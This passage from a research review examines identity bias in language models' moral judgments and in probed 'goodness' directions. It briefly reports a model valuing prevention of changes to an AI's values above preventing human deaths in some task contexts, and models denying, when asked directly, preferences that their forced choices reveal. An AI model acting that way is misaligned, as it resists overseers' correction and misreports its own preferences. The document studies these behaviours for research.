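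Refusals add to the asymmetry. Claude Fable 5 declined to answer 16 of the 50 questions about abusing a woman, and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 5 questions about abusing a woman and 3 about torturing one. Neither model declined any when the victim was a man. The averages leave out refusals. Counting each of Claude Fable 5's refusals as a 1 would lower its average for abusing a woman from 4.79 to 3.58 and widen the difference between the sexes from 0.27 to 1.48.

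Fulgu and Capraro (2024) had found the same pattern when they asked three earlier OpenAI models similar questions. All three treated abuse of a man as more acceptable than abuse of a woman, but showed no such difference for torture. Human participants in experiments by FeldmanHall and colleagues (2016) were likewise more willing to push a man than a woman off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing others. The models may have learned this tendency from human writing, although Bolzoni and Capraro say their data cannot confirm it. They also cite a study of 19 models by Jin and colleagues (2025), in which the models that departed furthest from human preferences protected female characters to an exaggerated degree.

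### Judging what women and men do

Swaps of the agent also tend to favour women. GenMO (Bajaj and colleagues, 2024) is a dataset of paired short stories that differ only in the protagonist's gender. Bolzoni and Capraro report that GPT, Llama, Mistral and Claude models judged the female character more favourably in 68 to 85% of cases, depending on the model. Si and colleagues (2026) found that ten models described men more punitively than women for the same conduct in a conflict. When Lam and Mesch (2026) asked models to recommend criminal sentences, several were more lenient towards women than men for intimate partner violence, but not for other offences.

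*Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo, 2026) used many more scenarios. The researchers took 550 first-person sentences from the justice part of ETHICS, which labels half of them fair and half unfair. For example, "I deserve a raise from my company because I work hard" is labelled fair, while "I deserve a pet from my parents because I am not responsible" is labelled unfair. The researchers wrote 26 variants of each sentence by changing the pronoun, the gender or the number of people, or by adding a name. Nine models then labelled all 14,850 sentences as fair or unfair.

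All nine models labelled sentences about women "fair" more often than sentences about men, by 2 to 14 percentage points. The most accurate model, Grok 4 Fast Reasoning, had a difference of 9 points. It also labelled sentences about non-binary people "fair" 24 points more often than sentences about women or men.

The result for non-binary people is harder to interpret because, in the third person singular, only they need an explicit label, as in "They, a non-binary person, deserve a raise". "He", "she" or a first name is enough to indicate a man or a woman. Some of the 24 points could therefore come from the mere presence of a label. Fernandes and colleagues suggest instead that texts about non-binary people often discuss equality and inclusion, so models associate the topic with fairness.

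Grammatical person also affected the verdicts. Grok labelled sentences addressed to "you" as fair about 10 percentage points less often than other sentences, a difference about as large as that from changing a woman to a man. Fernandes and colleagues conjecture that sentences addressed to "you" are often commands or accusations in the training data. A swap test should keep grammatical person constant, because otherwise researchers could mistake this effect for an effect of identity.

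The same data show whether gender produces an offset or a narrowed gap in the answers. Because half of the sentences are fair, we can calculate the gap from a model's accuracy:

gap = share of fair sentences labelled "fair" − share of unfair sentences labelled "fair" = 2 × accuracy − 1

Grok's accuracy was 0.766 for women, 0.746 for men and 0.737 for non-binary people, so the gaps were 0.53, 0.49 and 0.47. Gender therefore changed how often Grok answered "fair" much more than it changed how well Grok distinguished fair sentences from unfair ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy was 0.093 lower for non-binary people than for women, so the gap was 0.19 narrower. A ceiling effect may explain part of this narrowing, because a model that already labels nearly every fair sentence "fair" can only become more lenient on the unfair ones.

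Names can have a similar but smaller effect. *Prompt and Prejudice* (2024) put first names in front of ETHICS scenarios. On the justice scenarios, Llama 3 was equally accurate with women's and men's names (67.7%), but gave a positive verdict in 61.2% of cases with a woman's name and 58.5% with a man's. Since accuracy didn't change, the extra positive verdicts were wrong about as often as right. Positive verdicts were also 2.4% more likely with European names than with African ones.

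If a goodness score matches these answers, keeping the cash from a lost wallet should score lower when the finder is a man, and also when the owner is a woman. Swapping both people's genders at once could therefore hide both effects.

### Nationality and exchange rates between lives

Much of the evidence on nationality comes from choices about whom to save. In *Revisiting the Trolley Problem for AI*, Hatemo, Weickhardt and colleagues (2025) gave Llama, Mistral and Qwen models three versions of the trolley problem, in which saving several people means causing one death. They varied the age, gender and nationality of the people involved. All three attributes affected the decisions, and Bolzoni and Capraro report that nationality had the strongest effect. *Bias in Decision-Making for AI's Ethical Dilemmas* (2025) compared ChatGPT and Claude and found that such preferences depended on the dilemma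 as well as the model. It also found a strong preference for good-looking people.

Choices like these show which person a model would save, but not how much nationality matters compared with other things, such as the number of people saved. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure this by calculating exchange rates between lives. Their method has four steps:

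1. *Forced choices.* The researchers describe two outcomes, such as the rescue of ten people from the United States and the rescue of one person from Japan, and ask which "state of the world" the model would prefer. The model must answer "A" or "B". They ask again with the order reversed, and count how often each outcome wins.
2. *Fitted utilities.* They assume that each outcome has a utility that varies randomly from one choice to the next, with an average *μ* and a standard deviation *σ*. The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is then Φ((*μ<sub>x</sub>* − *μ<sub>y</sub>*) ÷ √(*σ<sub>x</sub>*² + *σ<sub>y</sub>*²)), where Φ converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability. They look for the values of *μ* and *σ* that best reproduce the model's choices.
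3. *A curve for each country.* They fit the formula *U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b* to the utilities of saving different numbers *N* of people from one country. The logarithm means that going from 1 life to 10 adds as much utility as going from 10 to 100.
4. *Exchange rates.* They find the numbers of people from two countries that have equal utility.

Suppose the utility of saving *N* people is ln *N* + 2.3 if they are Japanese and ln *N* if they are American. Saving one Japanese person then has a utility of 2.3. Saving *N* Americans has the same utility when ln *N* = 2.3, which makes *N* about 10, so the exchange rate is about ten American lives to one Japanese life.

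That is roughly the rate Mazeika and colleagues found for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Among the eleven countries they compared, Nigeria ranked highest and the United States lowest, with Pakistan above China and China above Japan. They describe these rates as evidence of "deeply ingrained biases", and point out that asking the same model directly may produce a denial that it values one country's people over another's. They also used linear probes to predict the utilities from models' hidden states, so the finding is relevant to goodness directions.

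An exchange rate of 10 sounds extreme, but it does not mean that the model almost always chooses the Japanese person. When the curves for two countries have the same slope *a*, the rate is

exchange rate = exp((*b*<sub>Japan</sub> − *b*<sub>US</sub>) ÷ *a*)

The rate therefore compares the effect of changing the country with the effect of changing the number of people, so a high rate can come from a strong response to nationality or a weak response to the number of people. A rate of 10 means that swapping the country changes the utility as much as multiplying the number of people by ten. If *a* is 1 and every *σ* is 1, a model with this rate chooses one Japanese life over one American life 95% of the time. If *a* is instead 0.2, because the model hardly responds to numbers, it chooses the Japanese life only 63% of the time at the same rate.

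An October 2025 rerun of the method covered newer models and added comparisons by race and sex. In Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers, one Black life was worth about eight white lives, and one South Asian life was worth eighteen. GPT-5's answers weighted most racial groups almost equally but gave white lives about a twentieth of the weight of the others, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 gave similar results. Most models' answers also weighted women above men. One woman was worth about 1.5 men in Claude Haiku 4.5's answers and 4.35 in GPT-5 Mini's. Only Grok 4 Fast's answers weighted people roughly equally by both race and sex.

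One comparison in the rerun suggests that the words for a group matter as well as the group itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave "undocumented immigrants" the highest value of any immigration category and "illegal aliens" the second lowest, although the two terms describe largely the same people. Swapping these terms is close to a placebo swap, and since it changes the ranking this much, the tester can't attribute differences between labels to the groups alone. Other tests show much smaller differences by race. In one set of everyday dilemmas from Shafiei and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6's net tendency to favour the described person differed by less than one percentage point between Black and white people.

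### What the question asks

Critics of the exchange rates have focused on the wording. The model is asked which state of the world it would prefer, but isn't told that the people in the other option die, so it could interpret the options as two pieces of news. News that someone in the United States has recovered from malaria, for instance, also implies that someone there caught it, which is rare and might indicate an outbreak. The same news from Nigeria would not suggest an outbreak. A model could therefore prefer the Nigerian news without valuing a Nigerian's life more.

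Spelling out the consequences makes the differences between groups much smaller. In a replication with the original wording, GPT-4o's rate was 6.2 American lives to one Japanese life. When each option also stated that the people in the other option would die, the rate fell to 1.7. The rate between Christians and atheists fell from 5.9 to 1.4. Nigeria still ranked above Japan, and Japan above the United States.

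Mazeika has replied that the researchers meant the options to be states of the world compared with an assumed background, and that making them mutually exclusive describes different states. So the two wordings need not give the same utilities. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but it weakens the original interpretation. If the utilities include everything a rescue implies about the rest of the world, an exchange rate reflects more than the value the model places on a life.

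Mazeika also said that letting models reason before answering brought the rates much closer to 1, which suggests that at least some of the bias affects only immediate answers. This doesn't show that reasoning removes bias in general. *Assessing Agentic Large Language Models in Multilingual National Bias* (2025) found that prompting models to reason step by step often made nationality bias worse in languages other than English. Grok 4 Fast Reasoning, which had the 24-point difference in the fairness study, was a reasoning model.

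### A neutral option

Forced choices prevent a model from answering that two lives are equally valuable. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested the effect of this restriction in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They asked GPT-4o to compare saving a person from one country with saving a person from another, for every pair of the eleven countries and in both orders. One version of the question had a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, and the other had a four-point scale without that option.

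GPT-4o chose "No preference" for every pair on the five-point scale, but ranked the countries unequally on the four-point scale, as it had in Mazeika and colleagues' study. Khan and colleagues conclude that such answers result largely from the question format and are not evidence of stable preferences inside the model.

The experiment supports a narrower conclusion. Each option involved one person, so it didn't test the trade-offs between different numbers of people that determine an exchange rate. Khan and colleagues also averaged ratings instead of fitting curves. A model that had learned to avoid ranking nationalities would be expected to answer "No preference" whether or not nationality affects its evaluation. In that case, the four-point answers show which option the model favors when it can't decline to choose.

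A forced choice also doesn't always produce a ranking. Mazeika has pointed out that a model can express indifference by always choosing the first option. The researchers ask each question in both orders, so each outcome then wins half the time and the fitted utilities are equal. A ranking requires at least a slight preference, but a forced choice can make a slight preference look like a strong one.

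Suppose the mean utilities of saving two people differ by 0.02. If each utility varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1, the model chooses the favoured person 51% of the time. If the standard deviation is 0.01, it does so 92% of the time. Fitting the standard deviation *σ* along with the mean *μ* doesn't fully solve the problem, because comparing only two outcomes gives the difference relative to the noise. Researchers also need comparisons with other outcomes, such as rescues of different numbers of people, to tell whether the difference is important.

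### The context of the question

Users seldom ask a model to choose between strangers' lives in the abstract. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the results hold when a model makes the same choices as part of a task. Five models chose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or with no task. The models could reason for up to 768 tokens before each choice.

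The researchers fitted utilities for 50 outcomes, including sums of money, rescued animals, and deaths prevented in seven regions of the world. For each pair of outcomes, they divided one utility by the other in each of the five contexts, then divided the largest ratio by the smallest. The median result was 2.47 on average across the models, and 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. For exchanges between money and human life, the median was 1.89.

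The factor of 2.47 compares the two most different of five contexts, while the typical change between any two contexts was a factor of 1.55. It also covers all 50 outcomes and uses ratios of utilities instead of numbers of lives from fitted curves, so it doesn't show that the rate between American and Japanese lives changes by that much. Ratios become unstable when a utility is close to zero, which may explain why the most extreme 5% of pairs changed by a factor of about 38 or more.

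The order of the outcomes is more informative about identity. Across all 50, the rankings from different contexts correlated at 0.96, since nuclear war ranks near the bottom and saving lives near the top in every context. The rankings were less stable among outcomes that concern human life and differ mainly by region, where the correlation between the two most different contexts averaged 0.71 across the models and was 0.42 for Qwen3-30B. When the task was a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a change to an AI's values above preventing one death for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when the task was a video blog and for none in the other contexts.

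Trhlik and colleagues also asked the models non-moral questions comparing 15 countries on six qualities, such as which has the more interesting culture. For Llama-3.3-70B, changing the context altered the results significantly in 37% of comparisons, while paraphrasing the question did so in 10% and changing the randomness of the output in 5%. Compared with its own average, each of the five models favoured richer countries more when given no task and poorer countries more when writing a video script. Most swap studies ask their questions without a task, so their results may come from one end of the range a model shows across contexts.

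### From answers to scores

These studies help predict which way a swap will shift a goodness score, but the size of the shift is much harder to predict. If the score follows the model's verdicts, harm to a woman should score lower than the same harm to a man, and a man's conduct should score lower than a woman's. A bias on one kind of question is also weak evidence of a bias on another. Grok 4 Fast valued women's and men's lives about equally in the exchange-rate rerun, while its reasoning version favoured women by 9 points in the fairness study. Bolzoni and Capraro also asked their ten models to guess whether a boy or a girl had written various short phrases. GPT-5.5 showed no significant asymmetry in its guesses, despite its large difference on the violence questions. DeepSeek V4-Flash answered 7 to all the violence questions, but guessed "boy" for feminine phrases much more often than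 "girl" for masculine ones.

A model that always answers 1 or 7 may still evaluate the two versions differently. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of answering 2 instead of 1 when the victim is a man, and a 0.1% chance when the victim is a woman. In 50 runs of each question, there is a 58% chance that every answer will be 1. The log-odds of answering 1 are 4.6 for the man and 6.9 for the woman, and a continuous score could detect that difference even when all the answers are the same.

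A tiny difference in a model's evaluation can also change its answer by six points, if the model answers 7 whenever the evaluation is above some threshold and 1 whenever it is below. We can't tell from the average rating whether Claude Sonnet 4.6's jump from 1.48 to 7.00 reflects a large difference in how it evaluates abuse of women and men, or a small one that crosses a threshold.

Exchange rates and trolley problems are also limited as predictors of goodness scores because they compare two people directly, while a goodness score evaluates one scenario at a time. Changing the format can change the results. Khan and colleagues had models assess pairs of cover letters that expressed different cultural values, first by comparing the two letters and then by rating each one separately. The results differed significantly for three of the six values. So even if a model prefers Japanese over American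 lives in a direct comparison, a scenario about an American won't necessarily score lower on its own.

The best way to compare a model's answers with its score is to present the same scenarios one at a time and record the model's probability for every possible rating. Researchers who can read a model's hidden states can normally read these probabilities too. They can then calculate how much each swap changes the log-odds and check whether that matches the shift in the score, even when the model's most likely answer stays the same.

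## How identity affects evaluation inside the model

The most direct way to test a goodness direction is to swap people's identities in moral scenarios and project both versions onto the direction. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have done this. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) describes three standard checks for moral probes. Researchers test the probe on moral words left out of its training, reword the test sentences, or write pairs in which a telltale word no longer matches the moral label. All three checks concern vocabulary and leave the people's identities unchanged.

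In the closest experiment, *Persona Perspectives* (2026) fitted probes for truth and morality in eight models, then applied them to politically controversial statements while each model played a liberal or a conservative. Wherever the morality probes' readings differed significantly between the two personas, they differed in the expected direction. The readings should depend only on the statement, but they also depend on the viewpoint the model has adopted. This is a problem for first-person scenarios, because changing "I am a Canadian tourist" to "I am a Brazilian tourist" may change the model's viewpoint as well as the person it evaluates.

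The other evidence is less direct, and it concerns three different quantities:

- *Movement of the whole state* is how far apart the hidden states of the two versions are, in any direction.
- *Readability* is how accurately a probe can tell which group a text mentions.
- *Movement along an evaluative axis* is how far the swap moves the hidden state between a good pole and a bad one. A shift in a goodness score is one example.

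Only the third concerns evaluation, but most of the measurements so far are of the first two.

### Movement of the whole state

In *Fair on the Surface?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) introduced FairGap, a benchmark for models that recommend films, books and games. They gave six open models (two of them versions of Qwen) a user's history and asked for ten recommendations. One sentence in the prompt stated the user's identity, and they changed only that sentence between versions. For example, they changed "The user is a woman" to "The user is a man", a person in their 20s to one in their 50s, or a Black individual to a white one.

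For each swap, they measured how much the list of recommendations changed, from 0 for identical lists to 1 for lists with nothing in common. They also measured the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between the two hidden states at the last token of the prompt. They averaged this distance over four depths in the network, giving more weight to depths where a probe could easily read the user's identity.

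The recommendations changed a lot, with most scores between 0.40 and 0.98. The hidden states changed much less, by about 0.001 to 0.07. To test whether the two changes were related, Lu and colleagues ranked users by each measure and correlated the rankings. Averaged over the six models, the correlation was at most 0.22 for any combination of dataset and attribute. In individual models it ranged from −0.15 to 0.38 and exceeded 0.22 in 10 of 54 cases.

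This weak correlation means that the overall size of the change in the hidden state at one token is a poor guide to its effect on the recommendations. A small change in a direction that affects word choice can alter the whole list, even when a larger change in another direction has no effect. The recommendations still depended on the hidden states, because the models chose their words deterministically, so different lists must have come from different internal computations.

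The correlation also depends on where researchers read the hidden state. For gender swaps in Llama-8B's film recommendations, it was −0.24 when they averaged over the words that state the user's gender, 0.06 at the last token, and 0.18 when they averaged over the whole prompt. The distance fell from 0.04 at the gender words to 0.00005 for the whole prompt. The choice of token position can change the sign of a result, so anyone running a swap test should make it in advance.

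Lu and colleagues highlight users whose recommendations stayed similar despite a large internal change, which a test of outputs would miss. In one condition, they split both measures at their medians, so a "large" change is large only relative to other users. This group contained 23% of users. It would contain 25% if the two measures were unrelated, so the figure adds no information beyond the weak correlation.

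The data also lack a placebo swap, such as "The user is female" for "The user is a woman", which would show how much the lists change when the wording changes but the identity doesn't. The layer-by-layer distances for Llama-8B's film recommendations are identical for gender and race at all four depths, which suggests a mistake in one of them. Recommending different films to women and men is also not obviously wrong, unlike giving different verdicts on the same theft.

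### Removing the gender direction

Lu and colleagues also tried to make the hidden states of the two versions more alike. In each layer, they computed a gender direction *v* in the same way as a goodness direction, using the averages for women and men. They then chose the five layers where these averages differed most and replaced each hidden state *h* with

*h* − (*h* · *v*) *v*

so that nothing remained along *v*. The table shows the results for gender swaps.

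| Model and task | Internal change before | Internal change after | Change in recommendations before | Change in recommendations after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, books | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, films | 0.0068 | 0.0009 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, films | 0.0011 | 0.0001 | 0.36 | 0.76 |

In the only three conditions the researchers measured, the intervention reduced the internal change by a factor of 1.7 to 7.9, but the recommendations for women and men became less alike each time. The paper's figures for race and age are estimates that assume a similar reduction.

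One possible explanation is that the edit removes more than the difference between women and men. Suppose the two versions have components of 5.2 and 4.8 along *v*. Setting both to 5 would remove the difference and leave the rest of the network with a familiar input. Setting both to 0 also removes the 4.8 they had in common, which may have served another purpose. Removing a random direction from the same five layers would show whether any edit of this kind makes the recommendations unstable. The result may also not generalize, since Karvonen and Marks (2025) had more success removing race and gender directions in hiring tasks.

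### Why the score can stay still

A cosine distance gives an upper limit on the shift in a goodness score if the two hidden states have the same length. If that length is *R* and their cosine distance is *c*, the distance between them is

*L* = *R* √(2*c*)

The score shifts by at most *L*, depending on the angle between the displacement and the goodness direction *w*. Suppose hidden states have length 100 and the gap between a good act and a bad one is 3.6, as in the earlier wallet example. At a cosine distance of 0.07, the highest average across depths in FairGap's main results, the swap moves the hidden state by 37 units, ten times the gap. Even then, the score can stay the same, because a hidden state with 4,096 numbers can move in 4,095 independent directions at right angles to *w*.

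Small cosine distances can be just as misleading. A distance of 0.001 corresponds to a displacement of 4.5 units, which could shift the score by more than the gap. Cosine distance also ignores length. If a swap made the hidden state 10% longer without changing its direction, the cosine distance would be zero, but a score of +2.0 would rise to +2.2.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) gives an example of an attribute that is easy to read but nearly at right angles to moral directions. In OLMo-3 models, a linear probe distinguished text in an AI assistant's voice from text in a neutral voice with about 94% accuracy. But the cosines between the voice direction and the directions for individual moral foundations averaged only about 0.08 in absolute value, so a change of voice would barely affect a score along any one of them.

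However, the voice direction had a projection of 0.51 onto a three-dimensional moral subspace, where 1 would mean it lay entirely inside. A direction can be nearly at right angles to several others and still lie in the space they span. For example, (0, 1) has cosines of only about 0.1 and −0.1 with (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), but it lies in the plane they span. A tester can check for this by projecting the displacement onto several moral directions as well as *w*.

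### Reading race from the hidden state

A probe can often identify race from a hidden state. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) trained probes on Qwen2.5, Mistral and Llama 3.1 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The texts came from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements, many of them hateful, about minority groups. The probes distinguished among Asian, Black, Latino and Native American with about 75% accuracy.

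This accuracy may come partly from differences in topic and stereotype, because the texts about different groups are not matched swaps. The researchers also averaged the hidden states over all tokens, including the words that name the group, so a probe could succeed just by detecting those words. A better test of whether identity affects the model's evaluation of an act would use matched scenarios and read the hidden state at the end of each one.

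Hu and colleagues then looked for neurons (individual units in the network) whose output points along a race direction, and listed the words that each neuron makes more likely. Many of the words name a group or a country. But in all three models, some neurons for Native Americans made "colonial" and related words more likely, and one Qwen neuron for Black patients did the same for "racism" and "segregation". These associations could lower a goodness score for a scenario about a Black person without any hostility towards that person, because the hidden state would also contain information about historical wrongs.

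The researchers used a second dataset, with 17,281 sentences from hospital notes, to compare labels with indirect hints, such as a patient's need for a Spanish interpreter. Probes trained on labels mostly picked up general terms such as "Asian" and "African". Probes trained on hints picked up particular countries, and the direction for white patients pointed to Russia because Russian was the most common language among white patients in the notes. A swap based on language or birthplace could therefore test how the model evaluates one country instead of a whole racial group.

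Being able to read identity from a hidden state doesn't show that the model uses it. To test this, Hu and colleagues asked the models to guess patients' race from the indirect hints. Llama wrongly labelled 395 of 537 white patients as Asian. The researchers then strongly reversed the effect of selected neurons when the models made these mistakes. Reversing the neurons for explicit labels corrected about 80% of Llama's mistakes, 75% of Mistral's and all of Qwen's, although Mistral's most common mistake occurred only 16 times and Qwen's 27 times. In Llama, the neurons for indirect hints had been more active, but reversing them had less effect, so activity alone was a poor sign of influence. The task was to guess race, so these results don't show that the same neurons affect moral judgments.

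*Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) reports a clearer case of identity having little influence on a model's answers. In the study, Mistral-7B-Instruct predicted how people from different demographic groups would answer survey questions. Replacing the entire identity in the prompt moved its predictions by only 3.9% of its total error, and it was almost equally inaccurate for every group.

How accurately a probe detects identity can also differ from how much swapping identities shifts the score, because a probe uses one text at a time, while a swap test compares two versions of the same text. Suppose scores vary between scenarios with a standard deviation of 1.8, and identity B lowers every score by 0.3. Someone guessing the identity from a single score would be right only 53% of the time, but the swap test would still show a drop of 0.3 in every scenario.

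### When "black" means a colour

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, studied what the words "black" and "white" represent inside Llama 3. They compared the base model with the aligned version, which has had further training to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. In an association task, the models matched "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver". A model with no preference would match "black" with the negative word half the time. The 70-billion-parameter base model did so 64% of the time and the aligned version 91%. When asked directly whether they agreed with such associations, the base model agreed 50% of the time and the aligned version 8%.

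To investigate the difference, they took the hidden states for "black" and "white" from these prompts in the 8-billion-parameter models. They inserted these states into a question about whether a hidden word referred to race or colour, and recorded how much the probability of each answer changed. The *race-blind score* is the change for "color" minus the change for "race". It is positive when the hidden states lean towards colour and negative when they lean towards race.

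| Wording | Aligned, association task | Aligned, direct question | Base, association task | Base, direct question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white" | 0.188 | 0.005 | −0.022 | −0.051 |
| Names suggesting race | −0.345 | −0.334 | −0.038 | −0.042 |
| Prompt says they are colours | 0.189 | 0.096 | −0.022 | −0.030 |

In the association task, the aligned model represented "black" and "white" almost exactly as it did when the prompt said they were colours. It clearly represented race when the prompt used names such as DeShawn and Jake. Direct questions about "black" and "white" brought the score only to about zero, so the hidden states favoured neither race nor colour. The base model's scores were close to zero throughout.

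Sun and colleagues suggest that the aligned model's safeguards against prejudice do not activate when it fails to represent race. To test this, they replaced the hidden states for "black" and "white" with those from the phrase "Race: black and white". The replacement reduced biased associations in the aligned 8-billion-parameter model from 97% to 71%, and worked best in early layers.

But if the model treats "black" as a colour, matching it with "revolver" or "guilty" may reflect the colour of guns or metaphors about darkness, not an attitude to Black people. The results with names support this objection. When names indicated race, the aligned model matched the Black names with the negative word only 38.5% of the time, less often than chance.

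The same ambiguity could affect a goodness score. To check for it, a tester can vary whether the passenger who finds the wallet wears a black or a white coat. If the coat's colour shifts the score as much as the passenger's race does, other associations of the words "black" and "white" may explain both shifts. Yu and colleagues found that moral directions form during the original training and that later training selectively changes them. The tester should therefore run the swap on both the base and aligned versions of a model, since a result for one may not hold for the other.

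### Social labels on a good–bad axis

In *Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Aggarwal, Gorti and colleagues (2026) used lists of positive and negative words to build an evaluative axis in six Llama and Qwen models, then measured where social labels fell along it. "Criminal" was the most negative label in every model. In a version of Qwen trained on the answers of a larger reasoning model, "Scientist" and "Citizen" also fell on the negative side, though they did not in the ordinary version.

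"Criminal" is a poor test of bias because it describes what someone has done, so a goodness direction should probably give it a low score. The change for "Scientist" and "Citizen" is more interesting, but neither word describes a gender, race or nationality. The researchers also projected single words rather than scenarios, and a word's position doesn't show how much it would change the score of a sentence about what the person did.

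An experiment on choices in the same paper suggests that a label's position on the goodness direction only weakly predicts behaviour. In 50 dilemmas, a self-driving car had to spare either criminals or another group, such as women. The probability of choosing the option with criminals ranged from 0.8% in Llama 3.1 8B to 100% in the smaller Qwen model, even though "criminal" was the most negative label in both.

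But these choices are hard to interpret. Aggarwal and colleagues mostly treat choosing the criminals as prejudice against them, but in their example prompt the choice is whom the car should *save*. Elsewhere, they describe the biased model as the one that consistently chooses the other group. The criminals are also the first option in the example and the formula used for two of the models. If the order never changed, a model that always picked the first option would appear to choose the criminals every time.

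### "We" and "they"

In *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) tested many more identities, 165 in all, covering areas such as religion, race, gender, profession and politics. They wrote 660 prompts about these identities, framed with "we" or "they", and ran them on GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large, Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B. For each prompt, they added up the probabilities of likely next words with happy associations and subtracted the probabilities of those with unhappy associations.

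This measure is related to a score on an evaluative axis. In a typical model's output layer, each possible next word has its own vector, and the log-odds of "wonderful" over "awful" depend on the hidden state's projection onto the difference between their vectors. Prama and colleagues added up probabilities for many words, so their measure isn't a projection onto a single direction. It also measures happiness rather than goodness, which can differ because an event such as a funeral can make people unhappy without being wrong to hold.

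Each model wrote 30 tokens after each prompt in 75 matched pairs. In all four models, the continuations of the "we" prompts were happier on average. The average difference was 0.11 for Llama-2 and about 0.06 for the other three, compared with a standard deviation of around 0.14 between continuations.

The scores for the next word alone are less clear. In the paper's table, every model's score is higher for "they" prompts than for "we" prompts, for example 0.267 compared with 0.233 in Llama-3. This is the opposite of the reported bias, unless the researchers reversed the sign for "they" prompts.

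The researchers also traced the effect to connections between parts of the network, mainly in the middle and later layers. In Llama-3, disrupting the most important 1% of connections reduced the bias measure by 36%, compared with 10% for the same number of random connections. But the disruption also damaged the model's general language ability, so some of the reduction may have come from worse predictions overall.

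These results concern the effect of "we" and "they", not differences between the 165 identities. They suggest that changing "we Brazilians" to "those Canadians" could shift an evaluative measure because of the pronoun alone. A swap test should therefore keep the narrator's relationship to the group fixed, just as a test of the model's answers should keep grammatical person fixed.

### Sixteen trolley problems

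*Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct* (Dasdan, Shah and colleagues, 2026) varied identity in moral dilemmas and recorded the model's internal activity. In all 16 prompts, pulling a lever would kill one person to save five. The prompts varied religion, political party, nationality, sports team, family, age, wealth and criminal record, with two prompts for each attribute and the groups reversed between them. None varied names, gender or race.

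The researchers recorded one answer to each prompt. The model recommended pulling the lever in eight cases and made no clear choice in seven. It recommended against pulling the lever only when this would kill a homeless person to save five wealthy people. It recommended pulling the lever when this would kill a wealthy person to save five homeless people.

One answer per prompt is too little evidence of a preference for homeless people, although this result looks like one. In four of the eight pairs, the model recommended pulling the lever for one version but not the other. We would also expect four if it had tossed a coin for each answer. In the pairs about party, nationality and criminal record, it recommended sacrificing the outsider or the convict but made no clear choice when the groups were reversed. With coin tosses, all three pairs would lean that way one time in eight. The model also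 made no clear choice in the ordinary lever problem, which doesn't specify anyone's identity.

Dasdan and colleagues measured the model's internal activity using automatically generated descriptions of neurons, not a moral probe. They counted a neuron as ethical if its description contained terms such as "moral" or "harm". Such neurons made up about 5% of the list, both in these prompts and in 15 others that varied how the trolley was diverted. In the typical prompt of either set, the most active ethical neuron ranked third among all neurons listed. Reclassifying one neuron, whose description mentions ethical dilemmas, as non-ethical lowered that rank to sixth in one set and seventh in the other.

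Even if these counts had changed with identity, they would not show which person the model favoured, because a neuron described as "ethical dilemmas" could be active whether the model approves or disapproves of an act. The researchers collected the neuron data and the verdicts in separate runs, so they also can't link a particular answer to the activity that produced it.

Repeating the prompts could show whether the model answers one pair of prompts differently. A researcher would need about 90 answers to each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a change from 50% to 70% in how often the model recommends pulling the lever. They would still need to test other scenarios to find out whether the difference applies more widely.

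## What a shift in the score would reveal

Suppose a tester swaps identities in a few hundred scenarios and the average score falls by 0.3, far more than random variation could explain. Then at least one premise of the argument for swapping identities must be false. The table lists six possible explanations. For each, it gives the premise it would make false and a check that would help identify that explanation.

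| Explanation | Premise that fails | Check | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The particular words move the score | 2 | Placebo swaps | Names from the same group differ as much as names from different groups |
| Goodness and group were correlated in the examples used to fit the probe | 3 | Refitting on balanced examples | The shift disappears |
| The model infers facts from the identity, such as poverty or danger | 2 | Stating those facts in both versions | The shift shrinks |
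| The model's own concept of goodness weighs people differently | 3 | Comparing scores with answers, and intervening on hidden states | Answers shift the same way, and undoing the shift inside the model changes them |
| Later training taught the model caution about protected groups | 3 | Comparing the base and instruction-tuned versions | The shift appears or changes sign only after tuning |
| The two versions really do differ morally | 1 or 2 | Asking people with opposing moral views | They also judge the versions differently, and can say why |

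The score should change when a swap makes a real moral difference, as it may when a slur targets a different group. Such differences should be confined to particular scenarios. A drop of 0.3 that also occurs when someone returns a library book late is unlikely to reflect a moral difference.

A shift can have several causes, so the tester should record how much of it each check removes. Suppose refitting the probe reduces the shift from −0.30 to −0.18, and stating everyone's income reduces it further to −0.05. If the gap between good and bad versions stays the same, the fitting examples account for 40% of the original shift, assumptions about income account for another 43%, and 17% remains unexplained.

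### Words and fitting examples

Placebo swaps should come first because they are easy to run and wording can have large effects. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) had six models fill a blank in a sentence with one of two first names. Across 300,000 responses, gender affected the choice most, followed by age, the name's popularity, and race. The preferences also depended heavily on the sentence. Since popularity mattered more than race, the placebo swaps should include common and rare names from the same group.

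A correlation in the fitting examples can produce a shift even if the model's own evaluation ignores the group. Suppose that good and bad scenarios lie a distance *G* apart along one line in the space of hidden states, and that groups A and B lie a distance *L* apart along another line at right angles to it. Let *p* be the share of good examples that feature group B, and *q* the share of bad examples that do. Subtracting the average bad state from the average good one then gives a direction that tilts towards or away from B, and a swap from A to B produces

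shift ÷ gap = (*p* − *q*) × (*L* ÷ *G*)²

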